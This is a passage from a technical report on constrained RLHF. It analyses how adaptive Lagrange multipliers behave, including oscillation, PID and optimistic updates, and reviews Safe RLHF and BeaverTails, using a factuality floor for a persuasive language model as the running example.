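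They acknowledge that a finer search would probably find a suitable fixed weight between 1 and 2.15, and that a fixed penalty can be the better choice when the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold. Some developers may see accuracy in persuasion that way, though that view would be hard to defend for a model that gives medical advice.

### A task that no weighted sum can specify

Without the KL penalty, even a perfectly chosen weight can fail to produce the required policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

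The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability every time, which gives exactly a third of the time in each place. Now replace the two requirements with weighted rewards, where time at the base is worth 1 and time in the regions is worth λ₁ and λ₂:

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy is at the base half of the time, which leaves too little for the two regions.
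- If either weight is above 1, the best policy stays in the region with the higher weight (or in either region, if the weights are equal) and never returns to the base.
- If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

In the last case, the right policy ties with others for the highest reward, so maximizing the reward isn't enough to find it. Strong duality holds, so the Lagrangian at weights of 1 still gives the correct optimal value of one third.

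The difficulty is general because some deterministic policy always maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, but the best policy under a constraint often has to be random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that deterministic policies produce the corners of the set of possible outcomes, and that mixtures of these policies produce the other best tradeoffs. Here, one suitable mixture alternates between the base and one region two-thirds of the time and spends the remaining third in the other region.

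The earlier example with two messages and no KL penalty has the same flaw. At the multiplier that supports the best mixture, both messages have the same combined score, so training does not favor that mixture over any other.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues deal with this by making λ part of the state that the agent observes. They train one policy for all values of λ, then keep updating λ while the agent operates. In the monitoring task, λ for a region rises while the agent is away, until the policy switches to staying there. This switching solves the task, which the policy can't do with λ held fixed. They prove that the agent meets its requirements over the long run and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to λ's step size. In a larger simulation with four regions, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

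A persuasive model built this way would take λ as an input, and the developer would have to fact-check its conversations throughout deployment. The model would alternate between more and less accurate periods, so people who talked to it during a less accurate period would get conversations below the factuality floor.

### Whether the KL penalty changes the conclusion

In principle, a fixed weight can recover the right policy if there is a KL penalty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the right policy is easy to recover when only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at the best λ, and the KL penalty guarantees this for the single-response problem. It breaks ties in favour of the policy closest to the reference model, and that policy can be a mixture. Suppose the reference policy in the monitoring task already chooses its moves with equal probability. With a KL penalty and both weights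 at 1, the best policy is the reference policy, which is the correct answer. The counterexample therefore doesn't rule out a fixed weight for RLHF with a KL penalty.

A weak KL penalty gives much less practical protection. Huang and colleagues show that the curvature of D, which is the rate at which the constrained score responds to λ, is the variance of that score divided by β. For a factuality floor:

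change in average accuracy per unit of λ = (average variance of accuracy within a prompt) / β

In the three-message example with β at 0.2, average accuracy stays between 0.79 and 0.81 if λ is set 0.1 too low or too high. With β at 0.01, the same error moves accuracy between about 0.66 and 0.84. When β is this small, a fixed weight has to be almost exactly right, and small changes in an adaptive multiplier cause large swings in the policy.

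### Why the guarantees weaken for a neural network

Everything so far assumes that training can produce any distribution over responses. A neural network can only produce the distributions that some setting of its weights gives, and the objective is not concave in those weights. A developer can always mix two policies by choosing at random which one responds, but averaging their weights generally doesn't produce that mixture.

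Ramirez and colleagues give an example with one adjustable number, x, between 0 and π/2. In terms of persuasion, let the persuasive effect be 1 − cos x and the inaccuracy be sin x, with a limit of 0.5 on inaccuracy. The best allowed value is x = π/6, where the persuasive effect is 0.13, but no fixed penalty on inaccuracy leads there. Any penalty weight below 1, including the correct Lagrange multiplier of about 0.58, leads to x = π/2, where inaccuracy is 1. Any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, where there is no persuasive effect. An adaptive multiplier with the plain update rule doesn't settle either, although a damped version reached the correct solution at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tested.

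A model that could choose at random between x = 0 and x = π/2 would do far better, with a persuasion of 0.5 at the same average inaccuracy. The fixed weight fails partly because this model can't randomise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes the general point that weighted sums can reach every efficient tradeoff when policies may be random but can miss some when policies must be deterministic. Language models sample their responses and can mix accurate and inaccurate answers to the same prompt, so this failure is probably less severe for them than the example suggests.

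Researchers have bounded the remaining gap but not eliminated it. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) relates it to how closely the network can match the ideal distributions. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) prove in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that their training method gets close to the best policy, within a distance that depends on estimation error and the limits of the network. Developers cannot use either result to predict how large the gap will be for a particular model. In the 2025 paper's tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, a multiplier computed in advance from the ideal distributions missed its targets. A developer who fixes λ this way would still need to measure the trained model's accuracy and might have to adjust λ and train again.

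## How the multiplier moves during training and why it oscillates

Developers rarely know the best value of λ in advance, so the training algorithm adjusts it while the policy is still changing. Each update to λ depends on the policy's past accuracy, and the policy takes time to respond to the new λ. These delays can make accuracy swing above and below the floor instead of settling on it.

### The training loop

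One pass through the loop has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current policy write responses.
2. Score each response for persuasion, r, and accuracy, a.
3. Convert both scores to advantages. An advantage is the difference between a response's score and the policy's usual score on that prompt. The combined advantage is A_r + λA_a.
4. Update the policy to make responses with a positive combined advantage more probable and the others less so, with the KL penalty limiting drift.
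5. Average the accuracy scores to get â, and set λ to max(0, λ + α(F − â)).

In the earlier example, message A shifts belief by 0.30 with an accuracy of 0.80, and message B shifts it by 0.22 with an accuracy of 0.95. If the policy sends them equally often, A's combined advantage is +0.0025 at λ = 0.5 and −0.035 at λ = 1. The increase in λ changes A from slightly encouraged to clearly discouraged, though neither of its scores has changed.

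Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, estimate the reward and the constraint separately in step 3, because λ may change too quickly for a single estimate of the combined score to keep up. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause huge policy updates. (Step 5 has variants too. Safe RLHF, for instance, updates the logarithm of λ.)

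### A run that starts above the floor

Suppose that accuracy would settle at 0.60 + λ if λ stayed fixed, and that each policy update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. With a floor of 0.80, the best λ is 0.20. The reference model starts with an accuracy of 0.90, λ starts at zero and α is 0.5. Running the loop gives:

| Step | Accuracy | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.797 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.723 | 0.13 |
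| 18 | 0.803 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.797 | 0.10 |

While accuracy is above the floor, λ stays at zero and the model trains for persuasion alone. By step 4, accuracy is just below the floor and falling by about 0.02 per step. λ starts to rise but has reached only 0.13 when accuracy hits its lowest point at step 10.

λ passes its best value at step 12. Accuracy is still below the floor, however, so λ keeps rising and peaks at 0.34 just as accuracy recovers. The excess then pushes accuracy up to 0.85, which gives up persuasion for accuracy that nobody required. λ falls too far in turn, and accuracy drops below the floor again at step 32. The next low is about 0.76, and later swings are smaller.

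Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons without hitting hazards. The multiplier and the constraint both oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes oscillation as a serious issue for this kind of training.

### When the updates oscillate and when they diverge

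A model with one adjustable parameter shows where the swings come from. Let x be the distance of the policy's parameter from its best value, and m the distance of λ from its best value. Close to the optimum, with λ above zero, the updates are:

x_next = x + η(−κx + gm)

m_next = m − αgx

Here η is the policy step size. The curvature κ measures how strongly the objective pulls the parameter back to its best value, and the slope g is the change in accuracy per unit change in the parameter.

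To find out how errors evolve, suppose that x and m are both multiplied by the same factor z at each step. Substituting this into the two updates gives

z² − (2 − ηκ)z + 1 − ηκ + ηαg² = 0

with solutions

z = 1 − ηκ/2 ± ½√(η²κ² − 4ηαg²)

When 4αg² > ηκ², the number under the root is negative, so z is complex and the errors oscillate. The squared magnitude of z is then 1 − ηκ + ηαg². If αg² > κ, this exceeds 1 and each swing is bigger than the last.

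The run in the table corresponds to η = 0.1 and κ = g = 1. For these values, the updates oscillate when α is above 0.025 and diverge when it is above 1:

| α | Length of a cycle | Size of each swing compared with the last | Steps for errors to shrink tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No oscillation | – | 2,280 |
| 0.02 | No oscillation | – | 82 |
| 0.1 | 69 steps | 20% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 28 steps | 70% | 90 |
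| 0.9 | 21 steps | 95% | 458 |
| 1.2 | 18 steps | 109% | Never |

Some oscillation is harmless, since errors shrink faster at α = 0.1 than at 0.02.

If λ stayed fixed, the policy's error would shrink by a fraction ηκ at each step. If the policy always settled at once, the error in λ would shrink by a fraction αg²/κ at each step. Oscillation begins when the rate for λ exceeds a quarter of the rate for the policy, so λ has to move much more slowly than the policy to avoid it.

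The ratio g²/κ is the eventual change in average accuracy per unit of λ. For a policy with a KL penalty, it equals the variance of accuracy within a prompt divided by β, so the updates diverge when α is greater than β divided by that variance. In the earlier example with three message types and a floor of 0.80, this limit is about 11 when β is 0.2 and about 1 when β is 0.01, so a weaker KL penalty requires a smaller α.

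Under the model's assumptions, step 5 reuses the accuracy scores from step 2, which describe the policy before its latest update. Fact-checking a fresh batch after the update instead barely changes the point where oscillation starts, but with η = 0.1 and κ = g = 1 it raises the divergence limit on α from 1 to 38. The extra fact-checking may be worthwhile if α has to be large.

Real policies have billions of parameters, but the same mechanism applies. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who showed that a system with many parameters behaves like a damped oscillator. The damping comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If the damping is positive in every direction, the continuous-time version of the updates converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way.

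### Why the model has to break the floor first

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write the multiplier as a running total. For a factuality floor, as long as λ stays above zero, this is:

λ now = λ at the start + α × (sum of F − â over all steps so far)

If λ starts at zero, it can rise only after measured accuracy has fallen below the floor. In the three-message example, the best λ at a floor of 0.80 is 1.58. With α = 0.01, reaching it from zero requires shortfalls that sum to 158 over the steps, such as a shortfall of 0.10 for 1,580 steps. In practice it would take longer because the shortfall shrinks as λ rises. If the policy adjusted instantly, λ would take roughly 2,400 steps to get within 10% of its best value.

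A larger α reduces the total shortfall needed. With α = 1, the shortfalls need to sum to only 1.58, which takes about 16 steps at 0.10 each. In the run traced above, increasing α from 0.02 to 0.5 raises the lowest accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but accuracy then oscillates more times before settling.

Stooke and colleagues tested this tradeoff on simulated robots over a wide range of multiplier step sizes. As the step size increased, the oscillations became shorter and smaller and then disappeared, but the robots also earned less reward. In one comparison, a step size of 0.1 made λ swing between extremes, which left the robot little opportunity to learn its task. The one-parameter model correctly predicts the shorter, smaller oscillations, but at large α it predicts that the updates diverge, not that the oscillations disappear. The model omits noise, the lower limit of zero on λ and the division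 by 1 + λ, which probably explains the difference.

A warm start sets λ near its expected value from the beginning to avoid the initial violation. Developers could estimate that value from the reference model's responses, using the formula for D(λ), or take it from a smaller training run. But if the model starts well above the floor, the loop lowers λ before the penalty is needed. Starting the traced run with λ at 0.20 raises the lowest accuracy only from 0.723 to 0.726 when α is 0.5. When α is 0.02, the same change raises the lowest accuracy from 0.64 to 0.79, because λ hardly falls before accuracy reaches the floor. A warm start therefore works best with a small α, or with λ held fixed until accuracy comes down to the floor.

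A guess that is too high makes the model less persuasive than the floor allows until λ comes down. At α = 0.01, surplus accuracy must sum to 142 before λ falls from 3 to 1.58.

Violations during training matter less for a language model than for a robot, which can damage itself or its surroundings. False claims made to a simulated listener mislead nobody. If people take part in training, the floor should hold throughout. Otherwise, only the released model needs to meet it.

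### Noisy and late accuracy scores

The average accuracy of a batch is only an estimate. In the three-message example at a floor of 0.80, individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the average of 64 responses is typically off by about 0.017. An error of that size moves λ by less than 0.0002 when α = 0.01 and by 0.17 when α = 10.

Noise also keeps λ slightly too high when accuracy is just above the floor, because a batch with unusually low measured accuracy can raise λ, but one with unusually high accuracy can't push it below zero. The model then ends up slightly less persuasive than it could be while still meeting the floor.

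Delayed scores are a bigger problem. Fact-checking is slow, so a developer might run it in the background and update λ with scores from several steps earlier. In the one-parameter model, if the scores are 10 steps old, the updates diverge at an α of about 0.10 instead of 1.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe related problems in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, where they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write dialogue. Early in training, the learned estimates of future reward were inaccurate, so λ could rise when the model was meeting the constraint or fail to rise when it wasn't. They got better results by updating λ with the rewards that the responses actually received. They also had to keep momentum low in the optimizer for λ. Momentum carries part of each past update into the next, and too much of it kept λ high after the model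 had met the constraint.

None of these measures corrects a systematic error in the fact-checker. If its scores are 0.05 too high on average, the loop will settle at a true accuracy 0.05 below the floor.

### Floors the model cannot meet

When no policy can meet the floor, λ keeps growing throughout training. In the three-message example, accuracy cannot exceed 0.95, so with a floor of 0.97 and α = 0.5, λ rises by at least 0.01 per step and reaches 10 within 1,000 steps.

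As λ grows, persuasion has less influence. In the version that divides by 1 + λ, persuasion has 9% of the total weight when λ is 10 and 1% when it is 99. In effect, training then maximizes only the accuracy score, even where the fact-checker is flawed. When Moskovitz and colleagues raised the thresholds by 10% in the GPT-2 experiments, the main objective no longer affected training, which pushed the constrained scores past the point where they were useful.

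A floor can also be temporarily out of reach, for example because the model hasn't yet learned to retrieve evidence. λ keeps rising until the model meets the floor, and the model then has to exceed the floor for many steps before λ comes back down. Control engineers call this integral windup.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes rapid growth of this kind when a constraint is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. Its proposed fix replaces the running total of violations with a weighted average that gives older violations progressively less weight. This limits the growth but makes the method inexact. When accuracy is exactly at the floor, a running total keeps its value, but the average decays to zero and so does λ. Keeping λ positive therefore requires a permanent shortfall in accuracy. If λ were 10 times the average shortfall, holding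 it at 1.58 would leave accuracy 0.158 below the floor.

Some training runs use a simpler safeguard and put a ceiling on λ. If λ reaches the ceiling, the developer can check whether accuracy is still improving or whether the floor is too high. A ceiling below the best λ would prevent the model from meeting a feasible floor.

### Average iterates and last iterates

A policy at one point in training is an iterate. Many guarantees for this kind of training apply only to the average of all iterates, while developers normally release the last one. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, distinguish the two:

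- Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all policies and the average of all multipliers approach an optimal pair.
- Last-iterate convergence means that the latest policy and multiplier approach one.

Their simplest example is a game in which one player picks x to minimize the product xy and the other picks y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% at each step, so they spiral outwards. But positions on opposite sides of the spiral nearly cancel, so the average position over the first full turn (63 steps) is only about 6% as far from the solution as the starting point. This game is the one-parameter model with no curvature (κ = 0), which diverges for any positive α. A KL penalty adds curvature, so the last iterate in that model converges if α is small enough, but this isn't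 guaranteed for a full neural network.

Suppose accuracy keeps alternating between 0.95 and 0.65 during training. The average is 0.80, so a guarantee for the average iterate could hold at a floor of 0.80 even if the final model has an accuracy of 0.65. To use the guarantee, the developer could store every version and choose one at random for each conversation, but about half the listeners would then talk to a version with an accuracy of 0.65. Averaging the weights of the stored versions is no substitute for choosing among them at random. In a task with two states, Moskovitz and colleagues found that averaging the policies themselves converged, but averaging the weights of neural networks did not.

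The guarantees can also be weak. For averaged iterates, one result gives a bound on the constraint violation that shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the number of iterations, so making the bound 10 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many iterations.

Plots that average several training runs can hide the oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged across runs, but in a single run the walker switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

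The practical remedy is to choose a good checkpoint (a saved version of the model) instead of the last one. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and point out that a run that violates its constraint during training may reach higher peak performance. When accuracy scores are noisy, though, the checkpoint that looks best will look that way partly because of luck, so developers should measure its accuracy again on new prompts.

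### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues recognized the standard multiplier update as a form of control that engineers have studied for decades. A thermostat that adjusts heating only according to the accumulated temperature error uses integral control, and it tends to overshoot. Engineers usually add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and often a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The combination is called PID control. For a factuality floor, the rule would be:

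λ = max(0, K_P × current shortfall + K_I × accumulated shortfall + K_D × latest fall in accuracy)

The developer chooses K_P, K_I and K_D. The accumulated shortfall cannot go below zero, and the last term is zero when accuracy is rising. If K_P and K_D are both zero, this is the usual update with step size α = K_I.

In the one-parameter model, the proportional term works like extra curvature. If each policy update uses the latest shortfall, κ becomes κ + K_P g² in both conditions. With K_P = 1 in the traced run, the updates oscillate above α = 0.1 instead of 0.025, and diverge above 2 instead of 1. At α = 0.5, the proportional term raises the lowest accuracy from 0.72 to 0.74 and reduces the first overshoot from 0.054 to 0.018. The integral term is still necessary because only it can hold λ above zero when accuracy is steady at the floor.

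The derivative term can raise λ while accuracy is falling but still above the floor. That would suit persuasion training, which often starts from an accurate model. The derivative term also amplifies noise, since the difference between two noisy averages is noisier than either, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both added terms.

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move around an arena and are penalized for touching hazards. The proportional term damped the oscillations and reduced total violations over a wide range of K_I. It also kept rewards high at levels of violation where the standard method could not. In one of the harder tasks, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

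They also dealt with the scale of the reward. Changing the persuasion reward from a 0–1 scale to percentage points makes the best λ 100 times larger, so the starting λ and all three settings have to change too. To avoid this, they rescale the constraint's influence on each update to match the reward's. With this rescaling, learning was nearly identical when they tested rewards 10 times larger and 10 times smaller.

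Later results are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the standard update, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues compared the standard update with PI control (no derivative term) on four navigation tasks. The table shows how often the agent exceeded its cost limit after first meeting it.

| Task | Standard update | PI control |
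|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | Never met the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

λ moved more smoothly under PI control in all four tasks, but violations fell in only two. Spoor and colleagues tested a single setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. The step size for the standard update was 0.035, or 350 times K_I, so the smoother λ may simply reflect slower adjustment. That could also explain why the agent never met the limit in the Goal task. The results are good evidence that developers can't copy PID settings from one task to another, but weak evidence against the method itself.

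Zhang and colleagues propose a more elaborate controller that estimates and corrects for policy drift not caused by λ. It also replaces the fixed threshold with one that moves smoothly from the current cost to the required level. In a simulated racing-car task with a common training algorithm, the agent exceeded its cost limit 81% of the time during training with the standard update, 72% with PID control and 47% with the new controller. These rates varied widely between runs. In a separate test on the same task, removing the moving threshold raised the new controller's rate from 33% to 65%.

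The moving threshold is easy to adapt to a factuality floor. Training could start with the floor at the reference model's accuracy and lower it gradually to F, so that λ starts rising before accuracy reaches F. If the floor in the traced run started at 0.90 and closed 5% of the remaining distance to 0.80 at each step, the lowest accuracy would be 0.77 instead of 0.72.

### Optimistic updates

The repair in ReLOAD changes the policy update as well as the multiplier update. Each uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to assuming that the latest change will continue. For the multiplier, this gives:

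λ ← max(0, λ + α(F − 2â + previous â))

If accuracy has fallen from 0.84 to 0.82 and the floor is 0.80, the update uses 0.80 as its accuracy and leaves λ unchanged, whereas the standard update would have lowered it. Apart from the limit at zero, this half of the method is equivalent to PI control with K_P and K_I both equal to α.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only one of the two updates optimistic isn't always enough for convergence. In the min-max game on the product xy, the players circle the solution without reaching it if only one is optimistic, but converge if both are. The policy update therefore needs the same correction. This requires keeping a copy of the previous value network, which estimates future reward, so that the old and new estimates can cover the same batch of responses.

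In one experiment, an agent moved a paddle to catch falling balls, with a limit on how long it could spend on the left side. Under the standard method, the agent alternated between catching every ball but staying too long on the left, and obeying the limit but missing balls that fell there. With optimistic updates, the agent waited on the right until the last moment, caught the ball and stayed within the limit.

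The researchers then assembled five robot-control tasks that make standard methods oscillate. They scored each method by its task reward minus a weighted penalty for breaking the constraint. At the end of training, ReLOAD had a higher average score in every task than the standard method, PID control, and a fixed multiplier. The walker with the height limit learned to move forward on its knees.

ReLOAD was designed to prevent oscillation, so testing it on tasks chosen because they oscillate favours it. On an existing benchmark whose thresholds were too extreme to cause oscillation, it mostly matched the other methods and did better only in the hardest settings. Its convergence proof covers an idealized problem in which training adjusts the policy's behaviour directly rather than through a neural network's weights. Researchers have since adapted optimistic updates to language models, where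 each extra accuracy estimate takes far more computation than it does in a simulation.

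## Training runs with an adaptive penalty on harm in Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues at Peking University published in October 2023, brought the adaptive multiplier to language models. They describe it as the first method to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. It trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Several other things changed between rounds, so the multiplier's contribution to that drop is uncertain.

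### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Annotators first checked each question-answer pair for risks in 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and terrorism. They labelled the pair safe only if they found no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, clear instructions for a crime would rank high for helpfulness but low for harmlessness.

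Ordinary RLHF asks annotators for one ranking that covers both helpfulness and safety. When Dai and colleagues tried this, annotators agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset from a sibling project, with 333,963 safety labels on about 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs. Annotators evidently found it easier to judge whether a pair was safe, where they agreed 81.68% of the time, than to judge which of two answers was more harmful, where they agreed 60.91% of the time.

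### A cost model with a meaningful zero

A limit on harm needs a scale with a fixed point, which ordinary reward scores lack. Dai and colleagues provide one by training the cost model, C, on the safety labels as well as the rankings:

P(y₁ is more harmful than y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C(y₁) − C(y₂))))

P(y is harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C(y)))

The second formula treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and harmful, which has a cost of 0. A response with a cost of 0 therefore has a 50% predicted chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance.

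The researchers trained a separate cost model on each round's data. The sign of the model's cost matched the safety label for 95.62% of test responses in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third, when the researchers had added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

### The update rule and its settings

Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average cost. Write J_C for the average cost minus the threshold, so that a positive J_C is a violation. Their update is:

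ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α · λ(k) · J_C

This multiplies λ by exp(αλJ_C) at each step, which keeps it above zero. They estimate J_C from a moving average of recent costs. The settings were:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Initial λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

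A threshold of −3 on the average cost doesn't limit harmful responses to 5%. If 80% of responses have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of +5, the average is −3, even though the latter 20% are almost certainly harmful.

Safe RLHF also handles the KL penalty in an unusual way. It gives half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. The result is equivalent to maximising

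(E[R] − λE[C]) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the helpfulness reward. Compared with the reward, the KL penalty has a strength of (β/2)(1 + λ), which is β when λ is 1 and about 50β when λ is 100. A large multiplier therefore also holds the policy closer to the reference model.

### Why a small multiplier recovers slowly

When αλJ_C is small, the update changes λ by about αλ²J_C, so 1/λ falls by about αJ_C per step. The number of steps needed to raise λ from λ₀ to λ₁ is then roughly:

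(1/λ₀ − 1/λ₁) / (αJ_C)

The standard update does not slow down when λ is small. It also appears in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. The table compares the two updates for α = 0.04 and a constant violation of 1.

| Starting λ | Steps to reach λ = 1 in Safe RLHF | Steps with the standard update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 13 |
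| 0.1 | 225 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 2,475 | 25 |

Half of the 2,475 steps go on raising λ from 0.01 to 0.02.

This matters for a model that starts well above its floor. Every surplus raises 1/λ, and later shortfalls must equal the total surplus before λ returns to its starting value. The standard update, by contrast, stops accumulating surplus once λ reaches zero.

Suppose a persuasive model starts with an accuracy of 0.95, the floor is 0.80, and accuracy falls steadily to the floor over 200 steps. The surpluses above the floor add up to 15. Accuracy gaps are much smaller than cost gaps, so let α be 4. If λ starts at 1, it falls to about 0.016 by the time accuracy reaches the floor. If accuracy then drops to 0.75 and stays there, λ takes about 300 steps to return to 1. The standard update with the same α would take five steps. In practice, accuracy would probably fall further during those 300 steps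 because there would be almost no penalty to stop it.

Setting a minimum for λ would shorten recovery. With a minimum of 0.1, the longest recovery in the table would take 225 steps, but a small penalty would always remain.

The rule has the opposite problem when λ is large. With α = 0.04 and a constant violation of 1, λ rises from 1 to about 4.4 in 20 steps and to about 176 in 27. Costs would normally fall before then, but a violation that the model can't fix quickly could make λ grow uncontrollably.

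### Results over three rounds

Training started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. About half of its responses had costs above zero and half below. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3, each starting from the previous model.

Dai and colleagues compared the models in pairs and converted the results to Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the pairs, the gaps were 245 and 268 points. On the usual Elo scale, the human results mean Beaver-v3 would beat Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

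The drop in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% was measured with human labels. Many of the test prompts were written to provoke harm, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

In each round, Dai and colleagues collected new responses and human labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. They found, for example, that Beaver-v1 sometimes refused a question and then answered it in the same response. Better data could explain much of the improvement, and they did not run three rounds with a fixed penalty weight for comparison.

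Safe RLHF reports the path of λ and the average cost for the first round only. Once the model met the cost limit, λ fell as intended, which left more room to improve helpfulness. But this run began with a model that produced harmful answers about half the time, so it doesn't show how the λ update behaves after the model has been under the limit for a long time.

### The comparison with fixed weights

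To test the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained models on R − νC, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but Safe RLHF still outperformed them.

This is good evidence that an adaptive multiplier can remove the need to search over fixed weights, but weaker evidence that it reaches models that no fixed weight can. With a KL penalty, the right fixed weight should in theory do about as well, and it may lie between the weights that Safe RLHF tested. A more direct test would train a new model from the start with the weight fixed at the value λ settled at, but Safe RLHF reports no such run.

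The KL penalty may also have differed between the two methods. If the fixed-weight runs kept the usual coefficient of 0.1, the run with a weight of 100 had a KL penalty about 50 times weaker than the one Safe RLHF would apply at λ = 100. Some of the damage at high weights could then come from the policy drifting too far from the reference model.

The comparison used one base model and one automated judge. It also measured how often each model beat Alpaca-7B, which the multiplier doesn't control. A comparison for a factuality floor would mainly need to measure how close each method gets to the required accuracy, and how persuasive its model is at that level of accuracy.

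### What carries over to factuality

A developer could reuse the Safe RLHF training loop almost unchanged, replacing the helpfulness reward with the persuasion reward and J_C with F − E[a], the shortfall from the factuality floor.

The measure of harm is harder to adapt. Annotators could label a whole answer as harmful by reading it, but an accuracy score averages checks on many separate claims. A message with 20 claims can therefore score 0.95 even if its most important claim is false.

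The BeaverTails experiments suggest that this kind of averaging hurts results. Ji and colleagues trained three versions of Alpaca-7B with an adaptive multiplier, each using a different measure of harm. The first used the learned cost model, and the other two used the highest and the average probability from 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. A fourth model learned only from a single ranking that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of the original Alpaca-7B.

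| Measure of harm | Preferred for helpfulness | Preferred for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| None (single mixed ranking) | 65.07% | 68.64% |

The model trained on an average across risk categories did worst on harmlessness, behind even the model with no multiplier. Ji and colleagues suggest that an answer with risks in several categories isn't necessarily worse than one with a risk in a single category. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dai and colleagues also got much weaker results when they replaced the cost model with a single safety classifier. Rankings seem to add useful information about how bad a response is. For factuality, annotators could check the claims and also rank messages by how badly they would mislead a listener.

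A learned model of accuracy would also be much faster than a fact-checker that searches for evidence. But it would rely on the text alone, which makes plausible inventions hard to recognise. The cost model was less accurate after the first round, which suggests that developers would need to keep collecting new labels as the persuader changed.

Accuracy scores can't go above 1, which gives them one advantage over learned costs. Because a learned cost has no such bound, a few extremely safe responses could offset a harmful one.

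But that bound can make an accuracy floor unreachable under Safe RLHF's version of the KL penalty, because the weight on accuracy, λ / (1 + λ), stays below 1 however large λ becomes. In the earlier example with three types of message, average accuracy can't rise above 0.88 if β/2 is 0.2. With a floor of 0.90, λ would grow without limit, although ordinary KL regularisation reaches 0.90 at λ = 3.55. The developer would have to weaken the KL penalty or put accuracy on a larger scale.

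The step size α also needs to be chosen carefully. The political persuasion experiments suggest that the best λ is roughly 0.03 to 0.06. With α = 0.04 and a steady shortfall of 0.05, Safe RLHF's update would take about 40,000 steps to raise λ from 0.01 to 0.05.

Safe RLHF covers only single answers to single questions, and Dai and colleagues leave conversations to future work. Their limit on harm covered misinformation, one of its 14 categories, but only about ethics, laws and safety. Accuracy in general counted towards helpfulness instead, and it is the first criterion for helpfulness in the instructions they gave GPT-4.

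### Later runs with the same method

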